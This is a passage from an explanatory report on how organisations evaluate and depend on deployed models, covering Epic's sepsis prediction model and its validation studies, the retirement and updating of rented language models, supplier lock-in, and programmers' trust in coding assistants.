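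A doctor who uses the model for some patients may also remember its advice when treating others. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which chance decides which doctors or other caregivers can use the model. Such a trial requires more patients, because those who share a doctor tend to have similar results. It also can't remove the influence of other models the hospital keeps running, so a hidden loop could still affect both groups.

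The ethical objection is that withholding a useful model harms people. Brantingham and colleagues ask whether police would be negligent if they had accurate forecasts of crime and failed to act on them. The objection is strong when there is already good evidence that a model helps, but without that evidence nobody knows which group is worse off. In the radiotherapy example, the patients without the model are better off. A hospital that uses an untested model on everyone is also running an experiment, but it learns very little from it.

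A hospital should still set a limit on the harm it will accept, and end the test early if one group is clearly doing better. It should also start the test when it introduces the model, while staff still know how to make the decision themselves. The withheld cases then give them regular practice, which makes the model easier to remove if the test goes badly.

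## Risk scores built into hospital record systems, 2017 to 2026

Most American hospitals that use prediction models get at least one from the company that supplies their electronic record system. The system already contains the temperature readings, laboratory results and drug orders that a model needs, and staff already have it open. The supplier can add a risk score to each patient's chart, and the hospital has to do little more than switch it on.

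Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 66% of American hospitals used predictive AI in 2023 and 71% in 2024. Their figures come from a national survey and include older statistical methods as well as machine learning. Of the hospitals using predictive AI in 2024, 80% had a model from the supplier of their record system.

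In 2024, 90% of hospitals using record systems from Epic Systems, the leading supplier, used predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals. Epic had 42% of the American acute-care market that year, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. Some of the gap is probably due to money and size. Epic's customers may be larger than average, and 86% of hospitals in groups used predictive AI, compared with 37% of independent hospitals.

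### Epic's sepsis model

Epic's best-known model predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Hospital managers had good reasons to want a warning system, since early treatment saves lives but the first symptoms are vague. Federal agencies also judge hospitals on their sepsis rates, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

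Epic also paid hospitals through an "honor roll," launched in 2017, for adopting its prediction models and making other technical upgrades. The news site STAT found that some health systems had received up to $1 million, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*. Insurers had paid clinics to use mammography software, but Epic was paying hospitals to use its own product.

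Epic released version 1 of its sepsis model in 2018. The model adds up weighted facts from a patient's record and produces a new score from 0 to 100 every 15 to 20 minutes. The weights are the same at every hospital. According to Healthcare Innovation, Epic calculated them from more than 400,000 patient visits at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. To start the alerts, a hospital mainly had to choose the score that would trigger one.

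*Local validation*, which means testing a model on the hospital's own patients, is a research project. Someone has to define sepsis, work out from old records when each case began, and compare those times with a huge number of scores. When Mass General Brigham, a Massachusetts hospital group, tested version 2, it stored the scores for five and a half months without showing them to doctors. Its researchers then compared the scores with the records of 198,494 visits, using three definitions of sepsis (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026, *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*). Few small rural hospitals have staff who could do this.

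### What the first large test found

Hundreds of hospitals were already using version 1 in June 2021, when Wong, Otles and colleagues published *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. They had tested the model on 38,455 hospitalizations at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system, and sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

The model's AUC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUC is the share of pairs, each made up of one patient with sepsis and one without, in which the patient with sepsis has the higher score. If two patients with sepsis score 9 and 4, and two without it score 6 and 3, three of the four possible pairs are in the right order, so the AUC is 0.75. Random scores would give 0.5.

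AUC doesn't measure how many alerts are correct, though Tech Brew (2021) took the result to mean that the model was right 63% of the time. If a score of 6 triggers an alert in the four-patient example, half the alerts are wrong and the model misses half the sepsis cases.

At Michigan, scores of 6 or more triggered alerts in 6,971 hospitalizations, or 18%. The model caught 843 patients with sepsis and missed the other 1,709, or 67%. The number of alerted patients that staff would have to examine to find one case was therefore

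6,971 ÷ 843 ≈ 8.3

Staff examining patients at random would have needed to examine about 15 to find one case. The alerts made the search a little less than twice as efficient.

Doctors were also already treating most of those 843 patients promptly. Only 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so staff would have to examine 38 alerted patients to find one whose treatment an alert might have sped up. That could still be worthwhile, because 38 five-minute checks take just over three hours, and Dutta and colleagues cite research linking each hour's delay in treatment to a 4% rise in mortality. But this calculation depends on each patient triggering only one alert, and on staff looking carefully at an alert after 37 unhelpful ones.

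Epic had defined sepsis differently from the Michigan researchers, one of whom, Karandeep Singh, did not accuse the company of miscalculating. Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently, and dated each case from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. It had therefore built a model to predict when clinicians would recognize sepsis, which they sometimes miss.

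### Label leakage

Version 1 also used antibiotics as an input. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics at 2:00. The patient's score jumps at 2:15, and the patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 3:00. The model appears to have given 45 minutes' warning, but the doctor suspected sepsis before the score changed. Researchers call this *label leakage* because the data used to make the prediction contains information about the answer, or label.

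In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested a sepsis prediction model on 77,582 hospitalizations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis. They calculated the model's accuracy three times, each time ignoring all scores after a different cutoff. They treated an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test as a sign that a doctor already suspected sepsis.

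| Scores counted | AUC | Alerted patients who had sepsis | Sepsis patients who set off an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the patient left hospital | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Until the first sign of treatment | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

Before the first sign of treatment, the model did no better than chance. About 5% of alerted patients had sepsis, roughly the same rate as among all patients. This stage matters most, because in 85% of sepsis cases doctors had ordered a test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

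Some of the drop may have occurred because a patient's record contains less data early in a stay, which would make prediction harder for any model. Whatever the cause, the alerts became accurate mainly after they had stopped being useful to doctors.

### Epic's defence

Epic replied in 2021 that the Michigan team had left out the validation and tuning a hospital should do before using the model, according to Tech Brew. It also argued that each hospital chooses its own threshold, and it pointed to the 183 patients doctors might otherwise have missed, Jercich reported in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*.

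The argument about thresholds is weak. Michigan's threshold of 6 was within the range of 5 to 8 that Epic suggested, and AUC doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alerts but missed even more cases of sepsis. The argument about tuning is better, but it means that hospitals should never have turned the model on without tuning it first.

Sepsis may also have been unusually hard to predict at Michigan. A later study of nine hospitals found that the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several illnesses at once, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. This strengthens Epic's case at hospitals with healthier patients, but it also makes average accuracy a poor guide to the model's accuracy at any particular hospital.

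Epic's strongest argument is that patients may have benefited anyway. It told Becker's that the model had reduced sepsis deaths at Yale by 7%. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments*, a 2024 review, offers some indirect support. Across 18 studies, patients had a 19% lower risk of death when the emergency department used a sepsis alert.

But that review covered sepsis alerts in general, and a hospital that introduces an alert may retrain its staff at the same time. Even a mediocre alert could save lives by reminding people to look for sepsis. A simple rule based on temperature and heart rate might then do just as well, and a hospital can't tell from the model's AUC whether it would.

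### Hospitals that knew and kept the alerts

Michigan had already paused the alerts once, in April 2020, a few weeks after its first Covid-19 patient arrived, because nurses complained that there were too many. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after the first Covid-19 case at 24 hospitals, including Michigan's. The share of patients who set off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21%. The total number of alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. The remaining patients were sicker, so some of the extra alerts may have been correct, but staff had less time to deal with them.

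STAT's *In the battle of sepsis algorithms, performance alone doesn’t predict victory* reports that other hospitals also turned the alerts off, and that doctors elsewhere ignored them. A hospital gets hardly any benefit from an alert that doctors ignore, but its managers may still believe they have a working safety system.

After the pause, the Michigan hospital went back to version 1 and used it for alerts until it changed to version 2 in November 2024. Researchers at its own university had reported more than three years earlier that the model missed 67% of sepsis cases, and had published the evidence of label leakage nine months before the change.

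Three other health systems, in Oregon, Georgia and Ohio, also used version 1 until they switched to version 2. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, compared the two versions at all four systems. They would have preferred to run both silently, so that alerts would not influence the doctors, but ruled this out because the hospitals "were dependent on these models for clinical care".

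This passing remark is unusually direct evidence that hospitals depended on a model they knew to be unreliable, though it is only a remark, and Michigan had managed without the alerts in 2020. The hospitals probably depended more on having some sepsis alert than on having this one. Guidelines strongly recommend screening for sepsis, and staff had routines for responding to alerts. When the four health systems moved to version 2, they kept those routines and changed only the model that triggered them. A hospital that withdrew the model without a replacement would have needed another way to screen.

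Harris Health, a public hospital system in Houston, knew less about Epic's sepsis model when it turned on version 1 in December 2022, about 18 months after the first Michigan study and a month after Epic released version 2. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 emergency visits from 2023. During that period, a warning interrupted doctors and nurses when they opened the chart of a patient with a score of 6 or more.

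The model triggered alerts in 7,183 visits, and sepsis followed within six hours in 550 of them, or about 1 in 13. Of all the alerts, 31% were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their hospital stay, but half of those alerts came after the sepsis had begun, and the median warning time was zero minutes.

Harris Health's staff could have read the Michigan study before they switched the model on, but a study from another hospital is easy to discount because the model might work better in a different population. The Houston researchers studied the model at their own hospitals, so that objection no longer applied there. But because the alerts were live, feedback could have distorted their results. A hospital can avoid this problem by testing the model silently first, as Mass General Brigham did with version 2. Once staff rely on the alerts, the hospital would have to turn them off to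 run a silent test.

### A better version that takes more work

The second version of Epic's sepsis model uses a more widely accepted definition of sepsis, and a hospital can train it on its own patients. According to STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms*, Epic now recommends this training before clinical use. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, quoted by Ethics Unwrapped, saw this as a retreat from Epic's earlier claim that a "plug-and-play" model could save lives.

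Version 2 is clearly better than version 1. Wong, Currey and colleagues compared the two on the same patients, across 227,091 visits, after each of the four health systems had trained version 2 locally. They set each site's threshold to catch 60% of the sepsis cases.

| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
| Alerted patients who had sepsis | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |
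| Alerted patients per case found | 7 to 14 | 4 to 8 |

Label leakage also seems to be a much smaller problem in version 2. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture.

Local testing still matters, because the threshold needed to catch 60% of cases was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory, in Atlanta. Epic recommends 25 as a starting point for evaluation. A threshold of 25 would miss more than 40% of cases at Michigan. It would catch more than 60% at Emory, but with more false alerts than a threshold of 37.

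The 60% figure also slightly overstates Version 2's performance. Version 2 can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without a blood count, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis before getting one. At Michigan these were 30% of all sepsis patients, so catching 60% of the rest means catching only about 42% of the total.

Results also depend on whether researchers measure accuracy per patient or per score. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 at three Massachusetts hospitals without training it locally. The AUC was 0.86 when they used each patient's highest score, but 0.62 when they judged scores hour by hour on whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The hour-by-hour evaluation found about 24 false alerts for every correct one.

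Hospitals can reduce the number of alerts staff receive by muting a patient's alerts for several hours after the first. In the Massachusetts data, an eight-hour mute reduced the AUC to 0.53, barely better than chance. Muting may hide real cases because a false alert in the morning can block a correct one in the afternoon.

In 2026, researchers at Northwell Health, a New York hospital group, combined 22 outside tests of Epic's prediction models, covering 2.3 million patients. TechTarget reports that the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65, below the range Epic had claimed. Epic replied that most of the tests concerned its first-generation models. This is a fair defence of version 2, but the results still matter for hospitals using version 1.

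In May 2025, Epic counted 125 health care organizations using version 1 and 78 using version 2, according to Dutta and colleagues. By August, 95 organizations with 731 hospitals had version 2, but more than 100 organizations still used version 1, nearly three years after Epic released its successor.

The extra work is a plausible reason for the delay. Before Mass General Brigham could test version 2, its staff had to match the model's inputs to their own records and train it on about 250,000 visits. Hospitals that chose version 1 because they could simply switch it on may be the least able to do this work, and they can avoid it by keeping the worse model.

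### Hospitals that had not looked

Many hospitals did not know how well their models worked. A University of Minnesota study found that 61% of hospitals using prediction models in 2023 had tested them for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). Hospitals that built their own models were more likely to test them than those that bought models. Paige Nong, who led the study, warned that poorer hospitals were buying models "off the shelf" that might not suit their patients.

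Chang and colleagues used the same survey but reported that 80% of hospitals had tested their models for accuracy in 2023. Their figure is probably different because it includes the 17% of hospitals that had tested only some or a few of their models. Without those hospitals, the share is 63%.

By 2024, 71% of hospitals with prediction models had tested all or most of them for accuracy, and another 11% had tested some or a few. Most of the rest said they didn't know whether they had tested any, although the survey had asked for the person who knew most about the hospital's information technology to answer. Hospitals that didn't know or reported no testing made up about one in eight of all American hospitals.

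Even these figures may overstate how much testing hospitals did. The hospitals reported on themselves, and a manager could answer yes after a quick look at a few charts. The survey also covers billing and scheduling models, so it doesn't measure how many hospitals had tested a sepsis model.

Michigan's managers had performance figures for their model, so they could decide that a poor alert was better than none while they prepared a replacement. A hospital that has never tested its model has no basis for that judgement and may keep the alerts by default.

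A hospital without researchers could still run a small check by having a nurse follow up 100 alerted patients. At the rates in the first Michigan study, about 12 would have sepsis, and two or three of those would not have received antibiotics in time. The nurse would learn how much work the alerts create for each patient they might help, but not how many cases the model misses, because missed patients don't set off alerts.

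## Building on rented language models, 2020 to 2026

A hospital can keep an old version of Epic's sepsis model for years, but a firm that rents a language model has to replace it when the supplier switches it off. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model through an API in 2020, and other suppliers followed. Switching models can be as simple as changing one name in a program, but most of the work is in adapting what the customer has built around the model.

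Suppose a furniture retailer uses a rented model to sort customers' emails and draft replies. The retailer knows the model makes mistakes, and over two years its staff have adjusted everything else to work around them. Some of those adjustments would carry over to a new model.

| What the retailer built | What carries over | What it must redo |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Most of the wording | Test them again and rewrite whatever suited the old model's habits |
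| Stored embeddings | The original documents | Convert every document again, but only if the embedding model changes |
| A fine-tuned version | The training examples | The training and the tests |
| Test cases | Nearly all of them | Any test that treats the old model's answer as the right one |
| Agent workflows | Business rules and the retailer's own tools | Connections to the supplier's formats and services |
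| Security approval | The analysis of the retailer's own data and risks | The review of the new model and, if it changes, the supplier |

A prompt written for one model may not work well with its replacement. If the old model wrote long replies, the retailer's programmers may have told it three times in the prompt to be brief. A new model that follows instructions more closely may then send customers one-line answers. Settings can also stop working. According to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, the API version of October 2026 rejects requests that include any of three settings that control how random the answers are.

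An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a text. The retailer's software compares embeddings to find the documents relevant to an email, but embeddings from different models can't be compared with each other. Usually one model makes the embeddings and another writes the replies, so the retailer can replace the model that writes replies without converting its library. Suppliers also retire embedding models. *Deprecation notice*, on OpenAI's customer forum, shows that in 2026 the company had to correct an email about upcoming shutdowns that wrongly included one of its embedding models. A firm that acted on the uncorrected email could have converted its whole library unnecessarily.

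Fine-tuning means training a supplier's model further on the customer's examples. The retailer keeps the examples, but it usually can't take the resulting model to another supplier. Microsoft's *Model retirements* gives fine-tuned models a different retirement schedule from their base models, so the retailer has to track two retirement dates.

Agent workflows can depend on a supplier's other products as well as its models. According to its *Deprecations*, OpenAI announced in June 2026 that it would close Agent Builder, a product for assembling agents, on November 30. Customers had to rebuild their workflows elsewhere even if they were happy with the model.

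The test cases are probably the most valuable item on the list, because the retailer can use them to judge any model from any supplier. Without them, it can't tell whether a cheaper model would work well enough, and it may stay with its current one for that reason alone.

### Why a better version can break things

Suppose the retailer has 1,000 test emails. Version 1 of its model handles 900 of them correctly and version 2 handles 930.

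| | Version 2 right | Version 2 wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1 right | 870 | 30 | 900 |
| Version 1 wrong | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 930 | 70 | 1,000 |

Version 2 fixes 60 of version 1's errors but gets 30 emails wrong that version 1 got right. These 30 *negative flips* are only 3% of all the emails but 43% of version 2's errors.

New errors introduced by an update matter most when people have learned to work around the old version. Suppose version 1 makes 100 errors in replies to customer emails, and staff catch them all because they know which kinds of email it gets wrong. Version 2 makes only 70 errors, but 30 of them are in emails that staff don't usually check. If staff keep checking the same kinds of email, they catch the other 40, and customers get 30 wrong replies where they used to get none.

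Bansal and colleagues described this problem in 2019. In their experiments, people learned when to trust an AI adviser, and an update that made the adviser more accurate could make the person and the AI perform worse together. The researchers proposed training each new version with an extra penalty for errors on cases the old version got right, which gives up some accuracy for compatibility with the old version.

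According to *FlipGuard* (2024), Yan and colleagues defined negative flips for image recognition in 2021 and reduced them by giving some training examples more weight. The same year, Xie and colleagues, in *Regression Bugs Are In Your Model!*, found negative flips in software that classifies text, even after the slightest changes to its training. *MUSCLE* (2024) extended the idea to cases that both versions get wrong. If a new version can't give a better answer, it should at least give the one users expect, because they may already know how to deal with it.

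Only whoever trains the model can apply these remedies, so the retailer has to hope that its supplier does. The retailer may not even know that the model has changed. In 2023 Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4 and found that the share of its programs that would run as written had dropped from 52% to 10%, mainly because the June version put formatting marks around its code. The model had not necessarily become worse at programming. A person could ignore the marks, but a customer's software that ran the code directly would fail.

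Newer work suggests that negative flips are still common. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, studied updates to small models that anyone can download. Five of the updates raised average accuracy by 4 to 20 percentage points. Yet on one set of programming tasks, each of the five new versions failed 10 to 17 tasks that the old version had solved. No old version had solved more than 125, so the negative flip rate was at least 8%. On a question about the loudest animal, one new version chose the howler monkey, where the old version had correctly chosen the blue whale. Updates to the best commercial models, which are much larger, may break less, but few outsiders can check them in the same detail.

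Predicting which cases an update will break would help the retailer. On one large set of multiple-choice questions, low confidence in the old model predicted these negative flips fairly well, with an AUC of 0.74 to 0.84, where 0.5 is chance. On the programming tasks the AUC was between 0.44 and 0.64, and the old model's confidence had been high in many of the cases that broke. Some other signals did better on programming, but they require numbers from inside both models, which suppliers of closed models don't reveal.

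Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of cases back to the old model. In the best of the three examples they discuss, this recovered 29% of the negative flips and raised accuracy by 1.8 percentage points. The other two showed no clear gain, because the old model gets some cases wrong that the update fixed. Suppose the retailer sends 100 emails back to version 1, including nine that the update broke. If the 100 also include four that the update fixed, the retailer gets five more right overall, but if they include 15, it gets six more wrong.

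Many customers seem to stay on old versions for a while. *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025) reports that when Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025, many users moved to it from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but demand for the older model remained substantial. Those who stayed may have feared negative flips or just been slow to switch. They could stay only while Anthropic kept the old model running.

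### How long a rented model lasts

In an older version of its page, whose last entry is from September 2024, Anthropic promised at least six months' notice before retiring a model. The little-used Claude 1 models were an exception, with 60 days. By December 2026, 60 days had become the minimum for every publicly released model.

| Model | Retirement announced | Retirement date | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|
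| Claude 2 | January 21, 2025 | July 21, 2025 | 181 days |
| Claude Opus 3 | June 30, 2025 | January 5, 2026 | 189 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | August 13, 2025 | October 28, 2025 | 76 days |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | October 28, 2025 | February 19, 2026 | 114 days |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | April 14, 2026 | June 15, 2026 | 62 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | 60 days |

Anthropic also publishes an earliest expected retirement date for each current model, usually a year after release. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lasted 14 months. If the retailer needed three months to test and approve a model, it would have used Sonnet 4.5 for 11 months and spent the last three of them testing a successor. Sixty days' notice would be too short for that testing, so the retailer would have to plan from the published date. Anthropic retires models because it needs the computing capacity for new ones.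 It has promised to preserve the old models and hopes to offer them again one day, but customers can't count on their return when planning.

OpenAI's notice periods for shutting down models vary. It gave six months' notice for some older image models in 2026. VentureBeat reported in *OpenAI is ending API access to fan favorite GPT-4o model* that developers got about three months to move their software off GPT-4o, although users attached to the model had resisted its retirement. OpenAI warns businesses not to rely on preview models for critical work unless they can switch at short notice. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown by paying for dedicated capacity, which gives large firms a way to delay switching.

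The company that hosts a model may set its own retirement dates. Google Cloud's *Model deprecations (MaaS)* gave existing customers until August 23, 2026 to stop using Claude 3 Haiku, four months after Anthropic retired it on its own API. DigitalOcean's *Model Support Policy* promises only 14 days' notice.

Requests to a retired model usually fail. Make, which sells automation software, warned users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any workflow with Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would stop working. Some of those users may not have known that Anthropic's schedule affected them. Some hosts redirect the requests instead. From November 19, 2026, Databricks sent requests for Gemini 3.6 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash at the same price, according to its *Retired models policy*.

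Redirection keeps a service running, but it can introduce negative flips without the customer noticing. Redirection is probably better than an outage for drafts that staff read anyway. A firm whose software acts on the answers without review might prefer an outage, because someone would investigate it.

Model names can cause the same problem. Suppliers often offer a dated name, which refers to one fixed version, and an undated name, which they can switch to a newer version. When OpenAI set December 11, 2026 as the shutdown date for the August 2025 version of GPT-5 mini, a customer asked in *Clarification needed*, a post on OpenAI's forum, whether the undated name would keep working and which model it would then refer to. A firm that uses the undated name avoids an outage when a dated version is shut down, but has less control over when its model changes.

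Once version 1 is retired, the retailer also cannot roll back to it. If the retailer discovers the 30 negative flips after that, it can rewrite its prompts, restrict what version 2 does or find another model.

However, regular model retirements should make it easier to leave a supplier. Suppose it costs the retailer $20,000 to test and adopt the same supplier's next version, and $35,000 to adopt a rival's model. While the current model remains available, the retailer can keep using it at no extra cost, so the rival must offer savings of more than $35,000. Once the supplier retires it, the retailer has to spend at least $20,000 anyway, so the switching cost that protects the supplier falls to $15,000.

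### Are customers locked in to one supplier?

*Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) argues that customers gradually lose their choice of supplier. Few companies can afford to build the largest models. Customers also fit their software to one supplier's embeddings and add its analytics and developer tools, so they have to replace several things at once to leave. If they have few alternatives, suppliers can also insist on contracts that disclaim responsibility when a model malfunctions.

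The computer scientist Ina Schieferdecker (2026), in *When Digitalization Transforms Itself*, thinks that firms may also become tied to the models that write their software, which she calls "software production lock-in". Even if the finished program would run anywhere, the firm's instructions, tests and agent workflows may suit one supplier's models, and its programmers will have learned how those models tend to behave.

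Klotz (2026), in *The Buy-or-Build Decision, Revisited*, considers a similar firm but is less worried, arguing that model suppliers are easier to replace than suppliers of application software. A firm that writes its own software with AI owns the code and could continue the work with models from several suppliers. Finished software can be harder to replace because the firm's records may be in the seller's format and its staff trained on the seller's interface.

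These arguments are conceptual, and none includes measurements of switching costs. They also conflict less than they seem to, because a firm can own portable code but produce it with a process that suits one model. Klotz's point is weaker for the furniture retailer, whose software calls the model every time an email arrives.

Switching to another supplier's language model in the middle of a long conversation can be expensive, but customers can avoid most of that cost by switching when a new conversation starts. Suppliers charge by the token, a fragment of text often shorter than a word, and give a large discount on text they have recently processed and stored. A customer who switches mid-conversation loses that discount on the conversation so far. *Measuring and Charging for Retained Context in Long-Context LLM Services* (2026) tested this by moving conversations from a DeepSeek model to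 a rival Qwen model. With 100,000 tokens of history, the first request to the Qwen model cost about 25 times as much as another request to DeepSeek. The lost discount explains the increase, since DeepSeek would have charged even more than the rival to process the same history afresh.

### What customers actually do

The best public data come from OpenRouter, a marketplace where software can reach hundreds of models through one API. In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) found that two popular coding apps and two popular chat apps on OpenRouter each used a mix of models. This shows that an app can work with several suppliers at once, though the mix may come from different users each choosing a different model.

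Fradkin also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its users mainly from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no obvious fall in the use of rival models. OpenRouter's customers can change suppliers without rewriting the connection, so prompts, habit or a real preference for Claude are better explanations than lock-in to Anthropic's API.

Demirer and colleagues added firm-level records from Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The share of firms using more than one model in a month rose from about 25% in mid-2023 to about 50% in mid-2025. Most firms with several models still gave more than 90% of their use to one, which suggests they were mostly experimenting. Nearly all the widely used models on Azure at the time came from OpenAI, so even a firm that used three models may have had only one supplier.

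The market as a whole moves much faster. The ten most popular models on OpenRouter in December 2025 accounted for about 60% of use there, and none of them had existed that February. Anthropic, Google and xAI each held the largest share at some point that year.

Demirer and colleagues estimated that open models, which anyone can download and run, cost 87% less than closed models with similar test scores. Yet open models accounted for only about a quarter of use on OpenRouter in December 2025. Lock-in could explain why customers paid more for closed models, but those models may also have qualities that customers value and the tests don't measure.

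By July 2026, the share of OpenRouter's traffic going to closed models from the four leading American laboratories had fallen to 23%, according to *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). Strong lock-in would have made so large a shift unlikely, at least among OpenRouter's customers. But the absolute use of those models was still rising, so the figures are clearer evidence that new work went elsewhere than that old work moved. For example, if closed models processed 75 of every 100 tokens, and total use then quadrupled while their share fell to 23%, they would now process 92 tokens and might have kept every original customer.

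Rival models are also close in quality. The same paper cites 2025 research in which open models reached about 90% of closed models' performance. A small gap makes a substitute easier to find but gives customers less reason to look for one. If a rival would handle 935 of the retailer's emails correctly instead of 930, it might do so by fixing 45 errors and introducing 40 new ones. The retailer would then have to find and deal with those 40 errors for a net gain of five emails.

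Even the same open model may behave differently at another host. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) tested six open models at competing hosts and found sharp differences in quality, which price did not reliably predict. One host's copy was nearly normal on knowledge questions but failed badly at multi-step reasoning. A customer that moves to a cheaper host should therefore rerun its tests, even though the model's name is the same.

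The usage data suggest weak lock-in for customers who reach models through a marketplace, but they are little evidence about anyone else. Switching may be much harder for a firm with a fine-tuned model or for an organization that must approve each supplier, such as the Pentagon, which began replacing Claude in 2026.

A second model is also a poor fallback if an organization uses it only a little and for different work. A retailer that writes advertisements with another provider's model hasn't learned whether that model can answer customers' emails. It could find out by having that model draft unsent replies to 100 emails a week that its current model also answers. After ten weeks it would have 1,000 cases to compare, and could estimate how many acceptable replies would become unacceptable after a switch. It would then have that estimate before a retirement notice for its current model forced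 it to choose a replacement.

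## Coding assistants: use without trust, 2021 to 2026

Coding assistants use language models to suggest or write parts of a program. GitHub, a code-hosting site owned by Microsoft, launched its assistant Copilot in 2021, according to CIO Dive. In 2025, most programmers in the largest surveys used such tools, and many said they distrusted the output.

Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, has asked about both since 2023.

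| Year | Use AI tools | Trust their accuracy | Neither | Distrust their accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 44% | 42% | 31% | 27% |
| 2024 | 62% | 43% | 27% | 30% |
| 2025 | 79% | 33% | 22% | 46% |

The usage figures come from Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026). The trust figures come from Wright (2023), in *Developers*, and from Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024) and *Developer Survey 2025* (2025).

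Published figures for the fall in trust differ. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) quotes both the 33% in the table and Stack Overflow's statement that trust had dropped from 40% to 29%. On the surveys' own scale, trust fell from 43% to 33%.

Much of that fall may be due to a change in who answered. In 2024, 37,302 people rated the tools' accuracy, almost exactly the number who said they used them. In 2025, nearly everyone who answered the question about use also rated accuracy, including thousands who didn't use AI. Stack Overflow (2026) reports that 49% of daily users and 30% of weekly users trusted AI in 2025. Given the size of each group, 36% to 42% of all users must have trusted it, so trust among users fell by one to seven percentage points rather than ten.

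People still commonly use AI they distrust. In the 2025 survey, 79% of respondents used AI and 46% distrusted its accuracy, so at least about a quarter must have done both.

Google's DORA research programme surveyed nearly 5,000 technology professionals in 2025. *How are developers using AI?* (Salva, 2025) reports that 90% used AI, 65% relied on it at least moderately, and 30% trusted it little or not at all. The last two groups may not overlap, so these figures do not show that anyone relied on AI while trusting it little. Another 24% trusted AI a lot or a great deal, the same share that DORA found for AI-written code in 2024, so the survey shows no collapse in trust.

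### What programmers meant by trust in 2026

Stack Overflow's *Developer Survey 2026* (2026), published in October, asked people when they trust AI.

| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| When I can easily verify the output | 48% |
| For many tasks, but not important decisions | 16% |
| For low-risk tasks only | 16% |
| Not for most work tasks | 12% |
| For many tasks, including important decisions | 7% |

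The 31% figure from 2025 and the 87% figure from 2026 come from different survey questions, although Stack Overflow presents them as a rise in trust. Someone who uses AI-written code only after checking it might have chosen "somewhat distrust" in 2025 but would count as trusting AI in 2026.

The question about use also changed, as Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) explains, so the first table can't be extended to 2026. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who used coding assistants or agents used them daily. Stack Overflow recruits mainly through its own website and mailing list, so its surveys may not represent programmers in general.

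### METR's first experiment

METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, tested whether programmers gain from a tool they distrust, which surveys can't show. The test ran from February to June 2025. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their own open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects averaged over a million lines of code.

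Each programmer listed real tasks, usually up to two hours long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin toss then decided whether the programmer could use AI for each task. When AI was allowed, the programmers mostly used Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. They completed 246 tasks in all.

The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they estimated that it had cut their time by 20%. They actually took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%). At that rate, a task that took 119 minutes with AI would have taken about 100 without it, but by the programmers' own estimate it would have taken nearly 150.

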